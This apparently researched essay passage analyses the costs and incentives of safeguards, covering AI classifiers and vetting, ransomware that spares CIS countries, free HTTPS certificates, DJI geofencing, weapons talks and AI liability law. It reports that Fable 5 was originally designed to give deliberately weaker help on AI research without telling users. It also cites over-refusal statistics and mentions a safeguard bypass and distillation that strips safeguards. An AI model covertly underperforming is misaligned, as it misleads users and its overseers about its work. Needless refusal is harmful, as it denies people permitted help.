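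Unlike bystanders in a war, the people affected by these false positives are paying customers who can complain or leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. By August the new version was sending about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published soon afterwards, reports about 60% fewer interventions per programming session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The gain to the operator, b, was large, and Anthropic replaced a crude test with a better one within three months.

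On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of the safeguards. Anthropic had to suspend both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

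Anthropic, which has an interest in playing down the incident, says that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. If so, the stricter classifier inconvenienced programmers but did little to stop attackers, who could use one of the other models. The government had raised the penalty (qS) for false negatives and attached none to false positives, so the company lowered its threshold. A penalty meant to protect outsiders can therefore make a safeguard less discriminating.

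Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". It chose a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, partly so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier can only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. The margin for Fable 5.1 is also wide, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater hacking ability. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

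Customers can object only to refusals they know about. Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to give deliberately less effective help with research on advanced language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry that followed, after which Anthropic made the safeguard visible and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Under the original policy, a researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have blamed the poor answer on the model's ability. Anthropic would then have heard few complaints like those that led to a better classifier in biology.

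Models also refuse harmless requests that no classifier has blocked. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives refusal counts for six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from public tests.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 354 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 394 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 568 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 774 | 13% |
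| GPT-5 mini | 1,025 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,403 | 24% |

These rates are far higher than users would see in everyday work, because such tests contain a disproportionate number of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refuse without reason on more typical prompts about subjects covered by its usage policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's small models did worse than their large ones, which suggests that models get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as their general ability improves. But those two small models are also older, and Google's small model did better than its large one.

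### Judging who is asking

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish them, however good it is, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

Anthropic does this by offering one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The stricter safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with an older model finishing the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked. Customers who do little security work probably lose much less, and Fable 5.1 still easily beat its predecessor, Fable 5, which scored 42.0%. But once a safeguard adds only about 1% to computing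 costs, the useful work it blocks can easily become a greater loss than the extra computing.

Vetting helps by changing the base rate. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about dangerous viruses intends harm, and vetting keeps out 99% of those people while admitting 90% of everyone else. Only about one in 900,000 of those admitted then intends harm. For this group, the developer can raise the classifier's threshold a great deal and still miss fewer dangerous requests than before. (These numbers are invented, and a real attacker might steal a vetted user's account.)

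Unlike a probe, vetting takes human work for each new customer. If checking an applicant costs $500, that is 1% of the bill for a laboratory that spends $50,000 a year on the model, but more than twice the bill for a student who spends $240. Vetting is therefore cheaper relative to spending for large institutions than for individuals, who are likely to remain behind the cruder safeguard.

Vetting is also slow. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists were still limited to the weaker Opus models for the time being. Anthropic had by then enrolled the first participants in a vetting programme for life scientists, which it runs with the US government. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out. A virologist in Nairobi with a good reason to ask was therefore treated the same as an anonymous stranger.

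### When developers spend the saving

Cheaper safeguards reduce risk if developers release the same models they would have released anyway, but developers may release more capable ones instead. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because they are wearing a seat belt. Competition makes it more likely in AI, because a developer that uses a safety improvement to release a more capable model can overtake its rivals.

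Trager, Bova and colleagues built a model of this choice with Nicholas Emery-Xu and others, which users can explore in their *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). Each developer has a curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. The developer can keep the added safety or accept more risk in exchange for higher performance.

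The outcome depends mainly on how much room the developer has to improve performance. Suppose its system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, this risk rises in proportion to performance, and a breakthrough halves it to 1%. If the developer is willing to accept a 2% risk in order to compete, it can double the system's performance and return to that level. If the technology allows only a 20% improvement, the risk rises to 1.2%. If performance was already at its limit, the risk stays at 1%.

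Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that safety research may help most when developers are reckless, because reckless developers already operate at the limit of performance. Cautious developers can respond to a small safety improvement by speeding up, which may cancel the benefit. A large enough improvement still lowers risk, because they eventually reach the limit too. In rare cases a breakthrough can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, considers this highly unlikely in practice. The limit may also move if safer methods help researchers invent more powerful systems.

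Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when computing power gets cheaper, which makes both safety and performance cheaper. In their model

z = A·X^α·p^(−θ) and p = B·Y^β

where z is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, p is performance, and X and Y are the amounts of computing it spends on safety and on performance. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves each. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

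If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 29% when θ is 2. Between identical competitors, cheaper computing therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this example. θ can be zero or negative where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars probably would.

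Anthropic's experience suggests that θ is positive for safeguards on language models. A weak model can answer any biology question without much danger, but a stronger one needs a classifier. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because of its greater hacking ability. Classifiers now need less computing power, but they have more to block with each more capable model.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a government could make a disaster as unlikely as it wished by subsidising one developer's computing heavily enough. That developer would be so far ahead that it could concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies are riskier, because helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes the overall outcome less safe.

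Being behind a rival also affects how much risk a competitor takes. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. By contrast, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who fell behind in a game chose unsafe development more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's previous choices. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about companies or governments, but it supports the assumption that competition, as well as a taste for risk, leads people to compromise on safety.

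*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever only when that risk is low. A safeguard that makes each step less dangerous could therefore remove a reason to slow down.

Anthropic says that its broad biology classifier let it release a more capable model, Fable 5, weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have. It seems to have used the safety that the classifier added to release the model sooner. This does not show that the classifier increased the total risk, since the model was much less useful to an attacker with biology blocked, and a competitor might have released something similar without the block. But counting only the harmful requests that the classifier stopped would overestimate its benefit.

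### Whether safer training makes models worse

The trade-off in these models may be small if training a model to behave safely reduces its performance only slightly. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In tests of security-related programming requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The newer model could just have a lower threshold for refusing, rather than being better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones.

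Mythos 5.1, by contrast, improved on its predecessor in both safety and ability. Anthropic reports that it scored better on most measures of alignment and was less likely to ignore explicit limits on a task. The same underlying model, tested as Fable 5.1, scored 52.6% on a test of scientific work, up from 24.7% for Fable 5. Safety and ability can therefore rise together, but these results don't show whether the safety training helped, because other parts of the training may also have changed. The two versions of Mythos 5, trained with and without exercises in accepting failure, come closer to a controlled comparison, but they gave only weak evidence that the exercises reduced ability.

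### Copies outside the company's control

A safeguard classifier protects only hosted models. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave out the classifier. They can leave out a probe just as easily, even though it uses the model's own calculations, so for them the removal cost R is zero. Developers of open-weight models have to rely on protection built into the weights, for example by filtering the training data.

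Developers can also copy a hosted model's abilities by training another model on its output, a process called distillation. Anthropic says that some do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. The resulting model can have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Anthropic has made distilling Fable 5.1 harder, for example by preventing new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Such measures can delay copying, but they don't stop a competitor from developing the same ability independently and publishing the weights.

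## Safeguards that became standard, and one that was withdrawn

Someone who runs a copied model without its classifier usually faces no penalty. Ransomware gangs in Russia, which encrypt victims' files and demand money to unlock them, do face a penalty for leaving out one particular check, and nearly all the big ones have included it.

### Ransomware that spares Russia

The DarkSide ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, in May 2021. When it starts on a computer, it first checks the system's language. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the program contains a list of countries to avoid, mainly members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. If the language matches one of those countries, the program exits without installing itself.

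The check takes a few lines of code and almost no time to run, so F/n and m in the operator's condition are close to zero. The benefit b is slightly negative, because the gang gives up the ransoms that Russian victims would have paid. The expected penalty, qS, makes the check worthwhile. Schneier on Security's *Adding a Russian Keyboard to Protect against Ransomware* (2021) quotes the journalist Brian Krebs as saying that Russian authorities generally don't investigate their own cybercriminals unless a victim inside the country files a complaint. A gang with no Russian victims can therefore work from Russia fairly safely.

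Suppose a gang earns $10 million a year abroad and could earn another $500,000 from Russian victims. If an arrest would cost it a year's income, the check pays as soon as attacking Russians would raise the yearly chance of arrest by about five percentage points. (These figures are invented, and a real arrest would probably cost the gang much more than a year's income.)

The best evidence of how common the check is dates from 2021, when Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, looked at ransoms since 2020 that it could link to major ransomware strains. More than 90% of the money went to strains that spare CIS countries, according to SC Media. ThreatDown's *Ransomware's Russia problem* lists 13 ransomware families, none of which attacked the CIS. These figures don't show that the check made the strains successful, since Russian-speaking gangs may have led the business for other reasons.

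Other cybercriminals avoid the same countries. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) examines a marketplace that sold access to infected devices in nearly every country, but not in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. (North Korea was also missing, presumably because so few people there are online.) The practice dates back to at least 2015, when Webroot's *Russians are not immune to Encrypting Ransomware* described a strain called CryptoWall 4.0 that shut itself down if it found a Russian keyboard setting. A different strain was spreading through Russia and Eastern Europe at the time.

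A computer's language is a rough guide to its location, so a Russian speaker in Chicago may escape an attack while a Moscow company that runs its computers in English may not. Krebs wondered whether Americans could protect themselves by adding a Russian keyboard to their settings. If millions did, the gangs would lose more ransoms and have a reason to develop a better test. They also have a reason to avoid infecting companies in the CIS by mistake. FeedBagel's *Ransomware Defense Trick*, a news digest, mentions a gang called Nova that apologised after accidentally infecting an oilfield services company based there.

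The check protects only people whose complaints could get the gang arrested. It doesn't protect a hospital in Ohio, although sparing hospitals would also take little code. Foreign police can impose a penalty too, but it seems to have been smaller or less likely. They appear to have disrupted two of the 13 families on ThreatDown's list, including DarkSide, while ten were still active. F, m and b are much the same whether a gang spares a Russian hospital or an American one, so the difference is in qS.

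### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, which stops other people on the network from reading or altering a page on the way. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a small file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the site controls its web address. HTTPS is similar to a discriminating AI system in who bears the cost, because the site's owner pays for the certificate and visitors get much of the protection. But encryption doesn't itself discriminate, and a scammer's site can use it as easily as a bank's.

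In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one address, according to FOSSlife's *Open Source Success*. A certificate that also covered all of a site's subdomains cost $766. Installing a certificate was complicated and easy to get wrong. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* attributes the slow spread of encryption to this complexity and to "adverse economic incentives".

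Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's server requests, installs and renews them. No employee has to approve anything, so each certificate costs very little to issue. A hosting company can also set up the process once for all its customers' sites, which spreads the fixed cost F over a large n. The Morning Paper's *Let's Encrypt* (2020) observes that better security usually makes systems harder to use, whereas this project improved security by making it easier to use.

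By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued more than 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019, *Let's Encrypt*). It then had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. At the 2015 price, certificates for all those names would have cost about $40 billion a year, so most of the owners would presumably have gone without.

Browser makers meanwhile began to penalise sites without certificates. In January 2017 Google's Chrome started labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. In the operator's condition, the penalty S is the loss of visitors caused by the label. Its probability q is close to one for Chrome users, because the browser checks every page automatically.

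Cheaper certificates lead site owners who value encryption a little to adopt it, and warnings lead owners who don't care about it to do so. Suppose a certificate costs a small shop $178 a year plus $60 worth of work, and encryption is worth $80 a year to the shop in customers' trust. The shop goes without. A warning that costs it $100 in lost sales would not change that, because the $180 it would gain by encrypting is still less than $238. The shop would adopt encryption, even without a warning, if the certificate were free and took $5 worth of work. A hobbyist who gains nothing from encryption would not do even that much work for it, but might do so to avoid a warning that drives readers away.

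| Date | Page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39% |
| August 2016 | 45.5% (Firefox only) |
| About five years after the launch | 84% (over 90% in the United States) |

The first and last figures come from the Linux Foundation's *Let's Encrypt*, and the middle one from a talk by the project's co-founder Josh Aas, reported in *Let's Encrypt* on Linux.com. The share rose by about 0.8 percentage points a month in the first eight months, before Chrome's warnings began, and by roughly 0.7 points a month from then until about the start of 2021.

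The warnings therefore did not obviously speed up growth. But they may have kept it from slowing, because the owners most willing to switch tend to do so first. Let's Encrypt also cannot be credited with all of the early growth. The share had already reached 39% when it opened, mostly because of sites that had their own reasons to pay for encryption, and it might have kept rising anyway. Counting page loads also gives large sites a lot of weight, so the figure could move more when a few large sites switch than when a million hobbyists do.

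Each change probably also made the other more effective. In December 2015, a warning on every unencrypted page would have appeared on 61% of page loads, and people would soon have learned to ignore it. Free certificates made unencrypted pages rarer and gave site owners an easy way to remove the warning. The cost terms F and m fell before qS rose.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company, controls 90% of the world market for consumer drones by one estimate, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. In 2013 it introduced geofencing. The software compared a drone's satellite position with a stored map and kept the drone out of restricted areas (Fortune, 2015). After a drone crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI prepared an update that blocked flights over Washington and created restricted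 zones around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) noted that most owners could decline to install it.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings on the pilot's screen. The drone now keeps flying if the pilot ignores them. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024 (DJI, 2025).

The no-fly zones often blocked people who had permission to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, can approve a flight near an airport automatically within moments, but the pilot still had to apply separately to DJI, where a person read every application. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying* that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace. A roof inspector could get an FAA time slot and lose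 the job while waiting for DJI. Firefighters helping in another district sometimes lost minutes or hours, though DJI could not point to a resulting death.

DJI's map caused further confusion because it followed international standards for the space around airports, which sometimes differed from the FAA's data. DJI also argues that pilots should be responsible for where they fly, and that regulators had a decade to require geofencing but chose other measures. One of these is Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone as a number plate identifies a car. Welsh added that a determined wrongdoer could get around geofencing by disabling the drone's satellite receiver.

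DJI had already paid to develop the fence, so its decision depended on the earlier condition for removing a check, R/n + b + qS < m. Removal took only an app update, so R/n was tiny. The expected penalty qS was about zero because the FAA does not require manufacturers to use geofencing. *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* reports that the agency confirmed this to The Verge. The benefit b was negative because of the lost jobs and complaints. The running cost m included staff who handled applications around the clock, a burden that Welsh said had been "growing exponentially". He denied that saving money was ever a focus, but the harm to customers was enough to make removal worthwhile even without a saving.

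The terms b and m changed. In 2015 the geofence probably had some value to DJI as a sign of good faith, while governments were still deciding how to regulate drones. That value shrank once governments had written rules that did not require the fence. Meanwhile more professionals were flying drones, so the fence stopped more legitimate flights and DJI had more applications to read. DJI denies that politics influenced the decision, though it was facing a possible American ban on its new products.

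DJI could have made the fence more discriminating instead of removing it. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports that researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University recommended linking manufacturers' fences to the FAA's approval system so the two would no longer conflict. That might have removed most of the false positives and the manual work near airports. DJI also considered keeping the fence around the most sensitive places, where few people have a good reason to fly, but decided this would still take responsibility away from the pilot. Its public safety director, Wayne Baker, compared such places to military bases, which put up their own barriers against cars, implying that the people who need protection should pay for it.

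Brendan Schulman, who used to hold Welsh's job, disagreed with the change. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the greatest effect on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. This answers Welsh's point about wrongdoers, because geofencing may still stop careless beginners even if criminals can evade it. Days before the American change, a small DJI drone had hit a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The drone was probably too light to need Remote ID, so the measure meant to replace geofencing might not have identified it.

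ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study, predicted more flights into protected areas without the fence. It also found that receivers pick up Remote ID only at short range. But its data come from when the fence was still in place, and they show that it did not reliably keep drones out. One drone flew over a federal prison in Indiana. Near Terre Haute airport, the researchers could match only 32% of flights to an automated FAA approval, though some of the others may have had another kind of permission. The earlier Embry-Riddle study had found geofencing largely ineffective unless it imposed strict limits.

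FAA reports of drones near airports do not show a lasting increase. Drone Industry Review (2025) counted 411 sightings in the first three months of 2025, compared with 327 a year earlier. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 320 for the first quarter of 2026. The near-doubling in that title is seasonal, since the second quarter of 2026 had 601 sightings, slightly fewer than the 617 a year earlier. The last quarter of 2025 also had fewer sightings (304) than the last quarter of 2019 (382), when the fence was in place.

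Sightings are a poor measure of what drones do. Pilots often report objects that nobody can later confirm, and the number of reports depends partly on how worried people are about drones. The figures also leave out flights over prisons and power plants. They make it unlikely that removing the fence caused a large, lasting rise in drones near airports, but they can't rule out a small increase in the risk of a rare and serious collision. Passengers, who had no part in DJI's decision, would bear most of that risk.

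## Treaties, liability and release rules

The FAA could have kept DJI's geofence in place by requiring it. Such a rule raises qS, the expected penalty for leaving out a safeguard, but only for people the authorities can find and punish. The treaties, liability laws and release rules that governments debated or adopted in 2025 and 2026 mostly affect large, visible organisations.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

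On 21 November 2026, members of the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

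The new talks can build on a text that a group of government experts adopted on 4 September. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, and cause death, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, the group's chair said that the definition excludes a weapon that attacks a particular enemy formation picked out by soldiers, but includes one that is given only a category and chooses targets within it. A drone with a lock-on module is therefore probably outside the definition, and the drone that looked for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia is inside it.

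The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari warns that it could cover sensors and software just because they might feed data to a weapon. It isn't clear whether governments meant to require legal review for all of these.

The text requires human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The most practical limits appeared in earlier documents. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts had agreed by 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of an operation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Such limits are an inexpensive substitute for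 discrimination. A drone confined for twenty minutes to a field that residents have left will encounter few civilians, even if its software is poor.

The experts removed some of the detail before they adopted the text. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to exercise control in practice. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

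The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to keep the July draft's clause against using weapons whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. A second proposed addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out targets such as a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but may be carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

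The two additions would be much easier to comply with than a general duty to recognise civilians, because software can already tell a tank from a person and would not need to tell a soldier from a farmer. But an army would have to give up autonomous attacks on infantry, which is a real sacrifice if it is short of soldiers. In the operator's condition, m would be small and b would be negative.

At the September meeting, Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, and argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States praised the new definition and the passages on human judgement, but asked for several more years of meetings on how existing law applies and proposed that governments voluntarily share their practices. Turkey had joined the consensus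 on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and is not a step towards a binding treaty.

### After the link fails

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that the experts' text leaves a gap. The text covers human control before and during an attack, but once jamming cuts a drone's link, only decisions made before launch can count towards anyone's responsibility. Nobody may learn what the drone detected. International criminal law requires intent, and a commander who chose a category of target may not have intended any particular death.

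Some lawyers reply that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does. The Zaporizhzhia drones partly support this view because they had no antennas, so the people who launched them could have known that nobody could call off the attack. A treaty could, for example, forbid launches without a working link wherever civilians are likely to be. Proving a violation would be harder, because a drone that sends back no video leaves only its wreckage as evidence.

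Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that the text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. The UN General Assembly has warned that autonomous weapons may spread to armed groups, but a treaty mainly creates duties for governments. It could lead a government to prosecute people who sell finished weapons to such groups, but it would do less about a group that assembles its own from civilian parts, just as the Mine Ban Treaty does little about homemade mines.

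### Who pays for harm to outsiders

Victims of an autonomous weapon usually have nobody to sue, since courts generally refuse to hear claims against foreign states over the conduct of war. Outside war, an injured bystander has to identify a defendant, prove carelessness or a defective product, and show that the carelessness or defect caused the harm. If any step fails, the victim or their insurer bears the loss.

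Recent laws make it easier in some ways to sue over harm caused by AI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Any injured person can claim, whether or not they bought the product, without proving that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one once the victim shows that it is likely. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

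These laws increase q for companies that victims can identify and that can pay damages. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it. A volunteer who removes a model's refusals and gives away the result is therefore probably exempt. The Californian law does cover people who modify AI systems, but a victim has to find them first, and someone who loses money to a scam can rarely tell which model wrote the messages. If the victim sues the original developer instead, the developer can argue that someone else removed the safeguards.

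Insurance could encourage care if insurers charged careful operators less. But in January 2026, new standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, gave insurers the option to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A large company without cover has more reason to be careful because it would pay for any damage itself, but this incentive is weaker for a small company, which can lose no more than it owns.

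Suppose a firm with $50,000 in assets runs a software agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million worth of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $500, so it would not pay $5,000 for a safety check that prevented the damage. If the law required full insurance, the premium without the check would be about $100,000, and the firm would buy the check. Many countries require drivers to have liability insurance for similar reasons, but insurers have decades of data on car accidents and very little on agents.

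Compulsory insurance doesn't help against operators who hide. After the NotPetya worm, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its own insurers, and the worm's makers paid nothing towards the claim. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the following year.

### Holding back the strongest models

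A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

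These measures are effective against a few American companies that host their own models, but a Chinese developer can publish weights without American permission.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what withholding a model's weights achieves when some people can get a similar model elsewhere. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal a model, copy its abilities by distillation or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, often have fewer alternatives. If each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ, then the capability that publication adds, measured t years later, is

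gain = q·e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group, whereas in the operator's condition q is the chance of a penalty. The term e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute.

In Commey's baseline, adversaries take an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take about 1.43. After one year of withholding, adversaries would have a 61% chance of having found one and defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have raised the chance of having such a model by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it would have hurt defenders more.

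But the rates are assumptions, and this comparison leaves out a third group. Opportunistic attackers, who misuse whatever is easy to get, have hardly any substitutes, so they get almost the full benefit of publication. They are also the least likely to build a target check. Withholding can be better overall, even when it delays defenders more, because of the harm these attackers do or because published weights can't be recalled.

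Commey compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each comes out best depends strongly on the range of values considered. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove an open model's safeguards, but that these may still deter casual misuse. This deterrent effect is weaker now that people can install a model with its safeguards already removed using one command.

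Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Under the model's assumptions, the probability of this is

[μ/(μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so that μ is 2. At the baseline rate for adversaries, a year's head start works 64% of the time. With 30 days, the longest period in the American order, it works about 15% of the time.

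### Weapons too small for the rules

A rule for the strongest models must define them, and governments have often done so by the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that such thresholds miss much of the software that armies use in weapons.

They point to Ukraine, which runs models with only millions of parameters on the Nvidia Jetson Orin, the kind of small computer investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones. The Orin is roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the H200, an Nvidia processor for data centres. Another example is Zhousidun, a Chinese-made set of images for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A processor that performs 10^14 operations a second would do about 6 × 10^19 in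 a week, so a targeting model trained on it for that long would use less than a millionth of the threshold.

Biden's order mainly addressed AI that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or hack computers, so missing a drone's targeting software does not show that it failed at its own task. Gupta and Reddie also object that governments can easily renegotiate a threshold when they have not defined the harm it should prevent. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a broad framework for controlling exports of chips and model weights. Within four months, it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025, the government approved sales of H200-class processors to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

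One proposal would define weaponisation by what people intend and what a system can demonstrably do, and update the tests as technology changes. These tests would identify a small targeting model if someone ran them on it. A government can require a company that wants a contract to submit its software for testing, but a group building drones in a garage will not volunteer. The proposed definition also covers any AI system used to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, so it includes careful weapons as well as crude ones. To favour careful weapons, a government would have to measure how well they spare civilians.

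### When only the careful comply

A common objection to all these rules is that they add costs only for people who obey them, which makes crude systems relatively cheaper. Gupta and Reddie note that large firms can afford reporting, secure facilities and outside evaluators, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot.

The operator with 100,000 units in the first example paid $70 per unit for a check and got back $120. Suppose a new rule adds $60 per unit in paperwork, but only for operators who declare their systems. Complying now costs $130, so the operator does better to stay undeclared and skip the check. If the authorities also catch twice as many evaders, the expected penalty rises from $20 to $40, the check returns $140, and complying is again the better choice. The objection is therefore strongest against rules with a lot of paperwork and little enforcement.

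Lawmakers can reduce the burden of regulation by exempting small firms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This avoids driving small developers out of the market, but they can also build crude systems.

Controls on components affect even people who never declare anything, at least when the parts are scarce. Common civilian parts that are bought and sold freely, like the Jetson Orin, are hard to control. Restricting better cameras and computers could even make weapons cruder, because a drone that attacks everyone needs that hardware less than one that has to recognise civilians.

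Controlling hosting and distribution looks more promising for altered language models, because a few accounts make many of the copies. A website could remove those accounts without identifying everyone who runs the models, and casual users would then find the models harder to locate. Removal would also inconvenience security researchers, unless the website offered them vetted access.

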